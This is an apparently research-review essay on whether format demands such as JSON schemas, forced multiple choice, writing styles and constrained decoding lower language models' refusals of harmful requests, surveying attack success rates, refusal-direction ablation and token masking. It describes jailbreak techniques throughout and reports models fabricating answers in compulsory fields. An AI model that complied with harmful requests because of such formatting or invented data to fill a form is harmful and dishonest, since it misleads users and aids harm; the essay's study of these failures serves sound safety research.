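# Do output format constraints compete with safety behaviour for shared capacity in language models?

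## What does it mean to say that formatting and refusing share capacity?

Developers train the same language model to answer in whatever format a user or program asks for and to refuse harmful requests. Several studies report that models refuse these requests less often when they must answer in a fixed format. The shared-capacity explanation is that formatting and refusing draw on the same limited resource inside the model, and that meeting the format leaves too little of it for refusing. There are also other explanations for the drop in refusals that don't assume a limited resource.

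*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gives a harmless example of a format requirement changing whether a model declines to answer. Usman showed thirteen models social-media posts with their engagement counts (such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies) but not the text of any reply, and asked how people were reacting, which nobody could know from that information. When Usman asked for a few sentences of prose, OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 declined to describe the reaction in 39 of 40 trials. Usman then asked for the same answer in JSON, a text format that organises data into named fields so that software can read it, and made the field for public sentiment compulsory. GPT-5.5 invented an answer for that field in all 40 trials. In a third version, every field also accepted a value meaning "insufficient evidence", and GPT-5.5 used that value every time.

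GPT-5.5 was abstaining here for lack of evidence, which differs from refusing to do harm, and developers may train the two separately. Still, changing the form alone removed a correct response that the model otherwise gave almost every time. The third version suggests that GPT-5.5 had lost only a place to put the answer. Results for the nine open-weight models in the study (models whose parameters anyone can download) are harder to interpret. These models mostly ignored the "insufficient evidence" value, but they also invented reactions in 65 to 100% of the prose trials, so the form explains less of their behaviour.

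### How models learn to follow formats and to refuse

Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a large body of text, then train it further to act as an assistant. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) names three aims the finished network must serve: language modelling, instruction following and safety. Following a format is one kind of instruction following, but developers also train for it directly. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) describes training a version of GPT-4o on complicated schemas, which specify the fields a JSON answer must contain and the values each may take. That version matched the required schema 93% of the time on OpenAI's own test, and OpenAI used software to make the remaining answers match.

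Safety training changes the same network as format training. Developers use ratings by people or by other models to reward responses that decline harmful requests. A typical refusal is a sentence or two of prose, with an apology and perhaps a reason. Format training and safety training rarely conflict in ordinary use, because most harmful requests in training call for prose and most requests for JSON are harmless. They can conflict when a harmful request also asks for output in a specific format.

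### Ways of imposing a format

The mildest format constraint is a format instruction, which asks the model in the prompt to answer in a given form, such as JSON, a list or one option letter. The model can still answer in another form. In all 40 of Usman's trials with compulsory fields, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote prose about why it could not fill the fields honestly.

JSON mode is a setting that developers can turn on in a request. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs*, it ensures that the answer is valid JSON, but not that it matches a particular schema. Constrained decoding goes further by using software to block, at each step, every token that would break the required format. OpenAI gives the example of a schema with a single numerical field called "value". The answer can begin with an opening brace, but once the model has written that brace and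 the first letters of the field's name, a second opening brace would be invalid, so the software lowers its probability to zero. The model chooses among the remaining tokens and can still put a wrong value in a correctly formed field.

Commercial systems that use constrained decoding can signal refusals separately from the formatted output. OpenAI returns a refusal in a separate field outside the schema, and Anthropic labels the whole response with "refusal" as the stop reason.

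A forced-choice prompt gives the model a closed set of options and asks it to pick one. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built questions with four harmful options and no option to decline. The forced choice is only an instruction, so a model can still refuse by giving an answer that isn't on the list.

A tool call is a structured message that a model outputs to trigger a program, instead of writing prose to the user. The developer can let the model choose between prose and a tool call, or force the call. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a strict form of tool call, in which constrained decoding guarantees that the tool's name and inputs fit the schema.

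Asking for a format and enforcing it can lower performance by different amounts, so the two need separate names. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define the format tax as performance when the model answers freely minus performance when it must use a set format. They found that most of the tax in open-weight models came from the request in the prompt, whereas *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcement caused most of the loss in the three models it tested.

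### Counting refusals

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a stated grader judges the model to have fulfilled, so it depends heavily on the grader. Wei and colleagues labelled answers by hand and counted any response on the topic of the harmful request as a success, regardless of its accuracy. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the grader, with three differently worded instructions, and settled disagreements themselves. They required the model to favour or justify a harmful option in substance, so a bare option letter did not count as a success. They also reported a stricter figure, Severe-ASR, which requires usable steps or information that makes the harm much easier to carry out.

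*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) counted refusals in one test by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier to check for harmful content. A phrase search suits prose but can miss refusals in other forms. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave Usman a refusal in valid JSON, using a schema it made up, with a status field indicating insufficient data. Attack success rates from studies with different graders are therefore hard to compare, and comparing formats within one study is safer only if the grader treats every format alike.

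### Three meanings of capacity

"Capacity" can mean the size of the network. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and activations are the lists, typically thousands of numbers long, that represent the text so far at each layer. Neither the parameters nor the length of those lists changes from one answer to the next. If formatting and refusing need the same dimensions of the activations, training for one may damage the other, which research on multi-task learning calls negative transfer. But a fixed limit on size cannot by itself explain why the same model refuses a request in prose and complies with it in JSON. The format demand would also have to activate something that interferes with refusal while the model answers.

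Capacity can also mean the computation and tokens available during one answer. A standard network does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so a longer answer gives it more computation in total, up to the token limit the developer sets. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) shows a shortage of this kind. Haiku 4.5 solved 88.7% of a set of hard competition mathematics problems when it could reason freely, and 52.5% when it had to use an elaborate JSON schema. Almost half of the JSON answers had hit the token limit. With four times the limit, the JSON score rose to 84.0%.

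A model probably doesn't fail to refuse because it runs out of tokens, since a refusal takes one sentence and a harmful answer usually takes many. Interference within the computation is a more likely cause. In Fan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score fell by 28 percentage points without the model reaching the token limit. Fan hypothesises that keeping track of brackets, field order and quotation marks left less capacity for the mathematics. Fan inferred this from scores alone, because the experiment used only models whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

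In the remaining sense, formatting and refusing compete for control of a single output. A model produces one sequence of tokens, and if that sequence is a form with every field filled in, it can't also be a refusal in prose. This is a conflict of priorities, and a larger network would still face it because it too could give only one answer. More computation would help only if it changed which answer the model gave. Chen and colleagues use "competition" in this sense when they describe their results as a competition between instruction following and harmlessness; they did not examine the models' internals. Much of the confusion about shared capacity comes from mistaking a conflict over the output for evidence of a shortage inside the network.

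### Five explanations

Fan gives the clearest version of the shared-capacity idea, though for reasoning and not for refusal. As the schema grew from one reasoning field to a set of steps and then to a full nested form, Haiku's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 86.0% to 55.3%. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost no accuracy in the original run, which Fan attributes to spare capacity. In a later rerun with the heaviest schema, Sonnet scored only about 60%, which Fan attributes to changes on the provider's servers. The idea applies to refusal only if recognising a harmful request, or acting on that recognition, is demanding enough for a JSON schema to disturb it. That is plausible for a subtle request but much less so for a blatant one.

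**Competing objectives.** On this view, the model is able both to follow the format and to refuse, but has learned to put following the instruction first. The idea comes from Wei and colleagues, who argued that training creates this conflict because the objective behind the GPT-4 family rewarded good behaviour while also keeping the model close to its original predictions. In one test, they added style rules that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal. GPT-4 then fulfilled 25% of 32 harmful requests, compared with 3% without the rules. When they reversed the rules to invite apologies, it fulfilled none. The reversed prompt also gave the model a list of rules to follow, so if following rules were enough to weaken refusal, that prompt should have weakened it too.

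**Mismatched generalisation** means that safety training covers much less than pretraining, so a model may have skills to which its refusals do not extend. Wei and colleagues also introduced this explanation, and their clearest example was text in an encoding that GPT-4 had learned to read, presumably from its pretraining data. GPT-4 fulfilled about a third of harmful requests in that encoding, while the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand them. They list "unusual output formats (e.g., JSON)" under mismatched generalisation, but the name of a JSON method in their results table groups it with style demands, which belong to competing objectives. A demand for JSON fits both explanations because it is an instruction the model is inclined to follow and a format in which it may have seen few refusals.

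Sometimes a model would refuse if the output format had a place for a refusal. In Usman's second experiment, the input was a customer-support ticket with no transcript of the call, and the form asked for the customer's sentiment from a closed list and a representative quotation as free text. GPT-5.5 invented the sentiment in all 20 trials, but in the same JSON objects it always wrote that no quotation was available. Both fields had to be written in JSON, so the burden of producing JSON cannot explain the difference. With harmful requests, Chen and colleagues found that adding an option to refuse cut GPT-4o's attack success rate from 34.3% to 1.3%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, the rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%, so most of its compliance had some other cause.

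Some models may need to write out their reasoning before they decide to refuse, and a format that demands the final answer at once prevents this. Fan separates this loss of reasoning from competition for capacity, with good reason. GPT-4o solved 17% of the mathematics problems when the JSON had room only for an answer, and 59% when it had an extra field for reasoning, even though the second schema was heavier. The evidence that reasoning helps with refusal is weaker. When Chen and colleagues tested the open-weight model Qwen3-8B with and without a thinking phase, thinking lowered its peak attack success rate on Chinese questions from 96.0% to 86.7% but made no useful difference on English questions.

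### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations may hold at once, to degrees that vary by model, but they make different predictions. Fan argued for the shared-capacity predictions about how model strength and format load affect reasoning. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not fix competing objectives or mismatched generalisation. The other entries in the table follow from the explanations themselves.

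| Explanation | Larger models | Heavier format demands | A little extra safety training | Internal measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared capacity | Lose less refusal, having more to spare | Refusal falls further as demands mount | Helps little, or costs performance elsewhere | Signals of harm and refusal fade as the format gets heavier |
| Competing objectives | Show no steady trend; training priorities decide | Insistence matters more than complexity | Helps a lot if the examples put refusal first | Harm signal stays, but the instruction wins |
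| Mismatched generalisation | May do worse, having learned more formats than safety training covered | Unfamiliarity matters more than load | Helps a lot in the formats it covers, less in others | Refusal signal is weak in unfamiliar formats, even simple ones |
| A refusal that the format cannot express | Gain nothing where software enforces the format | Refusal drops once, when its last outlet disappears | Does nothing until the format has an outlet | Refusal signal stays strong while the output complies |
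| Lost room to deliberate | Do better if they detect harm without written reasoning | A bare answer does more damage than a long form with space to reason | Helps if refusal becomes immediate | Harm signal starts weak and grows during reasoning |

Model size is the weakest of these tests, because a larger model usually differs from a smaller one in its training as well. Size alone can't explain the results of Usman's trials with social-media posts, which used three Claude models. Haiku, the smallest, always refused to fill in the form. The mid-sized Sonnet filled it with made-up information in 90% of trials, and Opus, the largest, mostly refused.

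Chen and colleagues' results on heavier demands are suggestive, but their experiment varied the load and the visibility of the harm together. They put the same harmful questions into seven increasingly demanding formats. On Chinese questions, the ASR of Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, was 65.7% when the prompt asked for a choice and a reason, then fell to 20.3% and 12.7% as the prompts asked for more. If there were simply a shortage of capacity, the ASR should have risen further. But the later prompts also asked for concrete procedures, which makes the harm more obvious, and the fall was smaller or absent when other models had written the questions.

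Chen and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra training on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless ones in the same format. The attack success rate on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65% to 0%, and accuracy on harmless ones rose from 86.7% to 93.3%. An earlier attempt with harmful examples alone had taught the model to refuse harmless multiple-choice questions too. If an 8-billion-parameter network had lacked the capacity to handle multiple choice and refusal together, 420 examples should not have fixed the problem without a visible loss of accuracy. However, this is one small model and one format, and the result is consistent with both competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

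### The refusal direction

Internal measurements mostly start from the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and influences refusal. To find it, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each set, at every layer and at the token positions just after the instruction. They subtracted the averages to get candidate vectors, r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless), and kept the one that worked best on separate instructions. In 13 open-weight models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing each activation's component along r stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones. The removal barely changed scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. A consistent rise in those scores might have suggested that refusal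 had been using scarce capacity, but nobody had retrained the models to use whatever the removal freed. The study did not establish whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as harm or danger, and it did not test the larger proprietary models.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) worked with eleven directions, which produce different styles of refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reviews two other results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction, read at the instruction, from a refusal direction, read just after it. They showed that some attacks suppress refusal while the harm signal remains. If requiring JSON similarly leaves the harm signal intact and lowers only the refusal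 signal, the network has detected the harm and the failure comes later, in how it uses that information. A capacity shortage that interferes with recognising harm would also weaken the harm signal, and weaken it more as the schema grows.

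## Do models refuse less when a prompt demands a fixed format?

Many models refuse harmful requests less often when the prompt demands a fixed format. The drop ranges across models from almost nothing to more than 90 percentage points, and more demanding formats do not reliably cause bigger drops. Most of the evidence comes from prompts that only ask for a format, so the models could still have refused.

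### Harmful requests as multiple-choice questions

The most direct test is the forced-choice study by Chen and colleagues, in which every question has four harmful options and no option to decline. Annotators wrote 300 questions in Chinese, 60 in each of five categories of harm, including fraud, violence and invasion of privacy. Native speakers proofread the English translations. Chen and colleagues put every question to 14 models in seven formats. One format was the question alone, and another attached the four options without asking for a choice. The other five added, one at a time, a multiple-choice label and requests to pick the most likely option, give the reason, provide a concrete procedure and suggest any better method.

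When the prompt contained only the question, the average Severe-ASR (the rate of answers with usable harmful detail) was 4.7% in Chinese and 5.0% in English. When the prompt asked for a choice and a reason, it rose to 53.4% and 51.7%. The increase appeared in all five harm categories.

The models in these averages behaved very differently. The table gives the ordinary ASR that Chen and colleagues measured for seven of them on the Chinese questions.

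| Model | Question alone | Options attached | Asked to choose | Asked to choose and explain | Asked for a procedure too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 1.3% | 21.7% | 31.0% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.7% | 4.0% | 28.0% | 65.7% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 4.3% | 56.0% | 72.3% | 49.0% |
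| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3% | 7.0% | 16.0% | 78.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 39.7% | 93.3% | 94.0% | 87.7% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave almost no harmful answers to the open questions, but fulfilled 31% and 72% of the same requests when they were posed as multiple choice. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed, and their highest rates of fulfilling harmful requests on the English questions were 4.3% and 4.7%. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, already fulfilled two in five requests when given the question alone.

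Some of the increase may come from how successes are counted, because a bare option letter does not count as one. The success rate on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 16.0% to 78.0% when the prompt asked the model to explain its choice. Llama may have already been choosing harmful options before that, but writing too little for them to count.

Adding the options made little difference to these seven models until the prompt also asked them to choose one, which suggests that the instruction mattered. The options mattered too. When Chen and colleagues removed them but still asked GPT-4o to answer and explain, its ASR on the Chinese questions fell from 31.0% to 8.7%. Keeping the options but dropping the request for an explanation left ASR at 30.0%, which is puzzling given the rule about bare letters, unless GPT-4o often wrote out the option it had chosen.

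Another control kept the harmful question but replaced the four options with harmless ones. Severe-ASR in four models fell from 26.7–71.0% to 2.0% or less, although the models still usually picked an option. The multiple-choice format alone therefore did not push them into writing harmful answers of their own. The drop does not mean that the models had started refusing again, because a harmless option is safe to pick.

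The models that resisted the human-written questions did much worse on questions written by other models. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 write 300 Chinese questions each. When asked to choose an option and explain the choice, Claude Sonnet 4 had an ASR of 56.3%, 95.7% and 99.7% on the three sets. On the GPT-5 questions, attaching the options alone raised Claude's ASR from 5.3% to 91.3%. That prompt didn't ask for a particular answer format, so the work of formatting can't explain the increase. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these questions may have been subtler or closer to the border of what counts as harmful. A low ASR on the open versions also doesn't necessarily mean that Claude refused them, since harmless answers are counted the same way as refusals.

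Multiple choice is also a simple format. The model only has to pick one of four options and explain its choice in prose, with no brackets, field names or nesting, yet this was enough to make several models comply with most of the requests. If the burden of formatting were the main cause, such a simple format should have had little effect on refusals. A conflict between following the instruction and refusing explains the result more easily.

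### Adding further demands

Like Qwen3-Max, other models complied less as the prompt asked for more. The average attack success rate on the Chinese questions fell by 21.4 percentage points when the prompt also asked for a concrete procedure, and by another 2.4 when it asked for a better method. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 78.0% back to 6.0%, slightly below its rate for the question alone.

This recovery was only partial. With all the demands in place, average Severe-ASR was still 31.6% in Chinese and 44.1% in English. In English, Llama-3.1-8B fell only to 49.7% when the prompt required a procedure, while DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B stayed at about 90% or higher. Those rates leave little room to rise, so these three models can't help decide between the explanations. GPT-5-mini fit a load account, but only for one step. Its ASR on the Chinese questions rose from 6.3% to 19.0% when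 the prompt required a procedure, then fell to 9.7% with the next demand.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their formats do not isolate one cause, so the recovery is only weak evidence against a capacity shortage. A cleaner test would request the same content and make only the formatting more elaborate.

Grading errors probably do not explain the main results. In a sample of 300 answers, GPT-4o's labels matched human labels 96.0% of the time for ASR and 92.7% for Severe-ASR. The study covers only single-turn how-to requests, so results may differ for other kinds of harmful questions.

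### Restoring refusals in multiple choice

When Chen and colleagues added a fifth option that let the model decline, the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply for most of the models they tried this on. On the English questions, it fell from 66.0% to 1.0% for Qwen3-Max and from 96.7% to 6.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The format was no less demanding than before, since the models now had five options to consider.

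Llama-3.1-8B was the exception. It chose the option to decline in only 2.0% of cases but refused in its own words in another 33.3%. It could evidently refuse without such an option, so the lack of one does not explain most of its failures to refuse.

Chen and colleagues also tried a short system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) that told GPT-4o to put safety and ethics first. Its ASR fell to 1.3%, the same as with the extra option, although the questions, options and format had not changed. Competing objectives would predict this result. The shared-capacity explanation could also account for it if the system prompt moved a limited resource from formatting to safety, but a shortage that one general instruction can undo is hard to distinguish from a difference in priorities.

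The fine-tuning pilot supports the same conclusion. It brought Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate down to zero, and the retrained model refused none of 60 new harmless questions. Chen and colleagues used LoRA, a method that learns a small correction to a network's existing parameters, so teaching the model to refuse in this format did not require a large change. They trained and tested on the same format, so the pilot doesn't show whether the new refusals would carry over to JSON or a table.

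### Requests for a list, a poem or Shakespearean English

Many of the harmful requests in standard safety tests already ask for a particular kind of output, such as a list, an article or a script. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) measured whether this affects the attack success rate (ASR). They took 2,134 requests from seven benchmarks and had GPT-4o reduce each one to a phrase naming the harmful aim, using only words from the original. They call the removed words the "style pattern". They gave both versions of each request to 36 models.

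In 32 of the 36 models, the full request had a higher attack success rate than the phrase alone. Mistral's models showed the largest increases, while Llama and Gemma models showed small increases or decreases. GPT-4o graded the answers, and two classifiers built for safety grading gave similar results.

A weakness of this comparison is that the removed words often include the verb that makes the phrase a request, such as "write" or "explain". A model that receives only a fragment may define it or discuss it in general terms, which the grader would count as harmless. Some of the extra compliance may therefore come from giving the model a clear task.

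Xiao and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, adding six styles to the same 50 harmful aims. On average, asking for a list raised the attack success rate by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for code, 5.1 for a legal document, 10.2 for a poem and 13.4 for a news story. Shakespearean English raised it by 28.7 points, and 31 of the 36 models became more compliant.

The request for a list is the closest of the six to an ordinary format instruction, and it had almost no effect. Shakespearean English had by far the largest effect, although it imposes no fixed structure. It may be hard to write, so load could still explain its effect, but that load would have to come from something other than brackets or field order. A simpler explanation is that safety training rarely covered this style.

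The increase in attack success rate (ASR) did not correlate significantly with model size, although the shared-capacity explanation predicts a smaller increase in larger models. The correlation with the length of the style pattern was 0.129, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation between requests, and the correlation with the pattern's complexity was even weaker. However, Xiao and colleagues measured the complexity of the request's wording, which can differ from the difficulty of producing the output.

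One of their results fits a capacity account better. Language models use attention to weigh earlier tokens, and the weights at each step add up to one, so more attention to one part of the text leaves less for the rest. Models that gave relatively more attention to the style pattern than to the harmful aim tended to show larger increases in ASR (a rank correlation of 0.456). The style may draw attention away from the harm, but a model that has learned to put instructions first might show the same pattern. Researchers also dispute how far attention weights explain behaviour, and the correlation did not appear on two of the seven benchmarks.

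### Training on a style and repairing the damage

Xiao and colleagues suspected that models learn to treat a style as harmless if it appears mostly in harmless requests during training. They found weak evidence for this in the OLMo models, whose instruction-tuning data are public. Word pairs from style patterns that had raised compliance appeared more often in those data than word pairs from patterns that had not. But Shakespearean English also had a large effect, and it is presumably rare in such data, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

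One experiment tested the idea directly by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on several versions of 1,000 harmless instructions, some with a request for a list or a poem and some without. Every version raised the attack success rate (ASR), but the increase was largest when the harmful test requests used the same style as the training data. Mixing in instructions without the style reduced the increase. Whether the style request came at the start or the end of the instruction made little difference.

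After training on requests for lists, the model was also more likely to fulfil harmful requests that asked for a list in different words, so it had learned more than a trigger phrase. The effect was much smaller for requests that shared only an opening word with the training data. The model probably refused fewer harmful requests for lists because every request for a list in this training had been answered.

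List training also did the most damage overall, including to refusals in other styles. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) had already found that rewriting harmless training answers as lists raised ASR from 13.0% to 55.5% after fine-tuning.

Xiao and colleagues then developed SafeStyle, a remedy that adds 50 refusals of harmful requests to the training data, with those requests rewritten in the same style as the other training examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 harmless examples in each style. The table shows how ASR on harmful requests in the same style changed from the original model.

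| Training and test style | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Safety examples in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 points | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

For poems, news stories and legal documents, ordinary safety examples repaired only part of the damage, and examples in the matching style repaired more. This supports mismatched generalisation, because refusals learned in one style did not fully extend to another. For lists, the two kinds of example worked equally well, so the support is weakest for the style that most resembles a format constraint. SafeStyle also did best when Xiao and colleagues compared seven strategies on styles not included in training.

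The demands of the format don't easily explain the figures for lists. Asking for a list raised the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 1.5 points across the 36 models as released. Training Llama on 10,000 list examples raised its ASR on list requests by 28 points. The training changed how the model responded to these requests without making lists any harder to write.

Fine-tuning could still have damaged refusal by overwriting parameters that both behaviours need. But if those parameters could not support both, restoring refusal should have made the model worse at the style. Xiao and colleagues measured style performance by how often a grader preferred the model's answer to GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning on lists raised this rate by 8.6 percentage points without safety examples and by 7.0 with SafeStyle. For poems, the gains were 16.8 and 16.6 points. Using many more than 50 safety examples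 lowered ASR further but began to reduce the gain in style performance. Competition could explain this reduction, but so could training on a larger share of refusals.

### Comparing prose with JSON and YAML

Most of the evidence so far concerns multiple choice and writing styles. *Multi-Axis Refusal Modulation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared harmful inputs that used the same words in prose and in structured formats. Llama 3.1 8B refused much less often when the input was in JSON, YAML, TOML or S-expressions, which organise data for software to read. XML was an exception, although it usually has more markup than YAML because it puts a tag before and after each item. If the amount of structure caused the drop, XML should have lowered refusals too.

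This experiment changed the format of the model's input, and reading JSON may differ from having to write it. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3 Medium. Once they stopped refusing, models from some families complied while others gave evasive answers, so a fall in refusals does not always raise ASR by the same amount. Tool descriptions are another kind of structured input, and *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found a weaker refusal signal inside a model when the descriptions were in a schema rather than plain text.

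Usman changed only the output format, but the experiment measured abstention, not refusal. In several of the results, format had no effect or the opposite of the expected effect. Claude Haiku 4.5, which always declined to fill in the compulsory form, invented a public reaction to the social-media posts in 55% of prose trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented one in 98% of prose trials, slightly more often than with compulsory fields. On the support tickets, none of the three Claude models invented anything in any format, but GPT-5.5 did. When the tickets included a transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly, so the tickets were not simply easier to refuse.

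Usman also added an instruction not to guess at people's sentiment. When models answered in prose, this cut invented answers from 39% to 4%, but when they had to fill in compulsory fields, it made no difference to four of the six models tested. Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft, went from always inventing an answer to never doing so, and it still returned JSON, with every field set to null. Each model had only ten trials, but Phi-4 was able to both produce JSON and abstain when instructed to, while the four unaffected models apparently prioritised the form over the instruction.

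Comparisons between formats also depend on graders that judge the content of an answer and ignore its presentation. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding fixed sentences before or after 600 model answers. Most of the eight automatic graders rarely changed their verdicts, but GPT-4o-mini reversed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts when a brief refusal came before an unchanged harmful answer, compared with 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A grading prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing reduced its rate to 1.7%.

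Zhou and colleagues added prose and did not test JSON. But a harmful answer in prose can easily include an apology or a warning, while a form with fixed fields may have no room for one. A grader that is swayed by such additions, like GPT-4o-mini, would then rate the prose answer as safer than the same content in JSON and exaggerate the effect of the format.

### The Failure-First reports

Failure-First's *The Format-Lock Paradox* (2026) makes the most explicit claim that formatting and safety compete. Failure-First, a research project that also sells safety assessments, uses "format-lock" for prompts that put a harmful request inside a strict format requirement. The paper proposes that format compliance and safety reasoning are two capabilities that both improve with training, and that whichever is stronger on a given prompt determines the answer.

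The evidence that models refuse less when a prompt demands a fixed format is weak. Failure-First gave 25 format-lock prompts to each of three leading models. Among the answers with usable verdicts, it counted 7 of 23 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as harmful (30.4%), 9 of 19 from GPT-5.2 (47.4%) and 5 of 21 from Gemini 3 Flash (23.8%). Another Failure-First report gives 42.1% for GPT-5.2, which would be 8 of 19, and a 95% confidence interval of 15.6% to 50.9% for Claude's rate.

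The headline finding that format-lock prompts raise ASR three to ten times depends on the baseline. In one earlier set of tests, the three models had baseline ASRs of 2.3% to 8.8%, and format-lock raised them 5.4 to 10.3 times. In the project's larger collection of results, the baselines were 11.4% to 25.0%, and the increase was 1.9 to 2.7 times. The report's introduction describes the harmful scenarios as the same with and without format-lock, but its list of limitations says they differ, so different requests could account for some or all of the increase.

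The grader is an even bigger problem. Failure-First graded answers with a version of DeepSeek-R1 that has only 1.5 billion parameters and had wrongly flagged 30.8% of harmless answers in a separate check. If it made the same share of errors here, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to have an attack success rate of about 31%, close to the 30.4% reported for Claude.

The results for small models also have problems. Failure-First reports that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters never refused in 115 format-lock trials, but a table in the same report lists two refusals by one of them. For some of its other scores, Failure-First counted any answer in the requested format as compliance, even when the JSON contained a refusal. By that method, format-lock prompts succeeded every time against all the defences tested. When Failure-First had a language model read the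 answers instead, the prompts succeeded in none of three attempts against some of the defences.

Failure-First's later claims are stronger but rest on even fewer trials. It reports that format-lock prompts succeed 100% of the time on leading models, based on three scenarios per model. A model that complied only half the time would still comply in all three scenarios one time in eight. In a separate test of four models, with 20 trials each, Failure-First found no statistically significant difference between models that reason before answering and those that don't.

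Failure-First acknowledges many of these limits and proposes a much more direct test of the format's effect, which would give five models the same 50 harmful requests in both prose and JSON. It predicts that JSON will raise ASR by 15 to 30 percentage points in models that usually refuse.

Even a clear result from that experiment would not establish that formatting and safety share a limited capacity. Failure-First calls them "partially independent capabilities" that compete for control of the output, which is closer to competing objectives than to shared capacity.

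The report's one argument about resources is that refusing takes more computation than complying. In reasoning models, the ratio of thinking tokens to answer tokens was 0.66 for refusals and 0.55 for compliant answers. But refusals are usually shorter, which raises the ratio without any extra thinking. According to the same report, reasoning models also think 75% longer before complying than before refusing, which suggests that refusing takes less computation.

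## Does constrained decoding remove the chance to refuse?

Constrained decoding can make a refusal impossible by blocking every token that a refusal would need. This happens when the schema accepts only fixed values and none of them is a refusal. If the schema has a free-text field, the model can still decline there.

### How token masking works

At each step of an answer, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding changes these probabilities before the software picks a token.

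The software first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are valid. At each step it works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text and sets the probability of all the others to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one again. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, give the formula, which in simpler notation is:

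P′(v) = P(v) / Z if the grammar allows token v, and P′(v) = 0 if it does not

P(v) is the probability the model assigns to token v, given the prompt and the text so far, before the constraint is applied. Z is the sum of P(v) over the allowed tokens, so it measures how much probability the model assigns to valid continuations without the constraint.

Suppose that after a harmful request a model gives probability 0.92 to a word that opens a refusal and 0.08 to an opening brace (these numbers are invented). If the grammar requires JSON and allows only the brace here, Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens, is 0.08. The refusal word's probability drops to zero and the brace's rises to 0.08 / 0.08 = 1. If a free-text field follows, the model may still refuse there, say with probability 0.6. If every field accepts only fixed values and none of them is a refusal, the model cannot refuse.

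Without the mask, this model would refuse 96.8% of the time, with 92% of answers being refusals in prose and 4.8% (0.08 × 0.6) being refusals in JSON. With the mask and a free-text field, it refuses 60% of the time. Its chance of refusing after an opening brace is 60% in both cases, but the mask makes every answer start with a brace, which the model would otherwise do only 8% of the time.

The smaller Z is, the more the mask distorts the model's choice. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and is zero when they are identical. For a single masked token, the KL divergence of P′ from P is −ln Z, which is about 0.1 when the model had put 90% of its probability on allowed tokens and about 2.5 in the example above. The mask therefore changes little when the model was going to follow the format anyway, and most when it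 was about to refuse in prose.

### Why a blocked refusal is not evidence about capacity

Constrained decoding applies its mask after the network has computed the next token's probabilities, and the mask changes neither the prompt nor the parameters. If the prompt is the same with and without the mask, the activations before the first token are also the same, including any signal of harm or refusal, and so are the probabilities before masking. A refusal blocked by the mask at this point therefore doesn't show whether formatting and refusing share capacity.

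Once the response begins with a brace, the model's activations can differ from those in a prose response. If the model then refuses less often in a free-text field than in prose, the cause could be the burden of writing JSON or a lack of JSON refusals in training. Only this second part of the drop in refusals can help decide between these two explanations.

In commercial systems, the effect of constrained decoding is hard to separate from the effect of the prompt. When a developer turns on structured outputs, Anthropic also adds a system prompt that explains the format, so a comparison of Claude with the feature on and off changes the prompt as well as the decoding.

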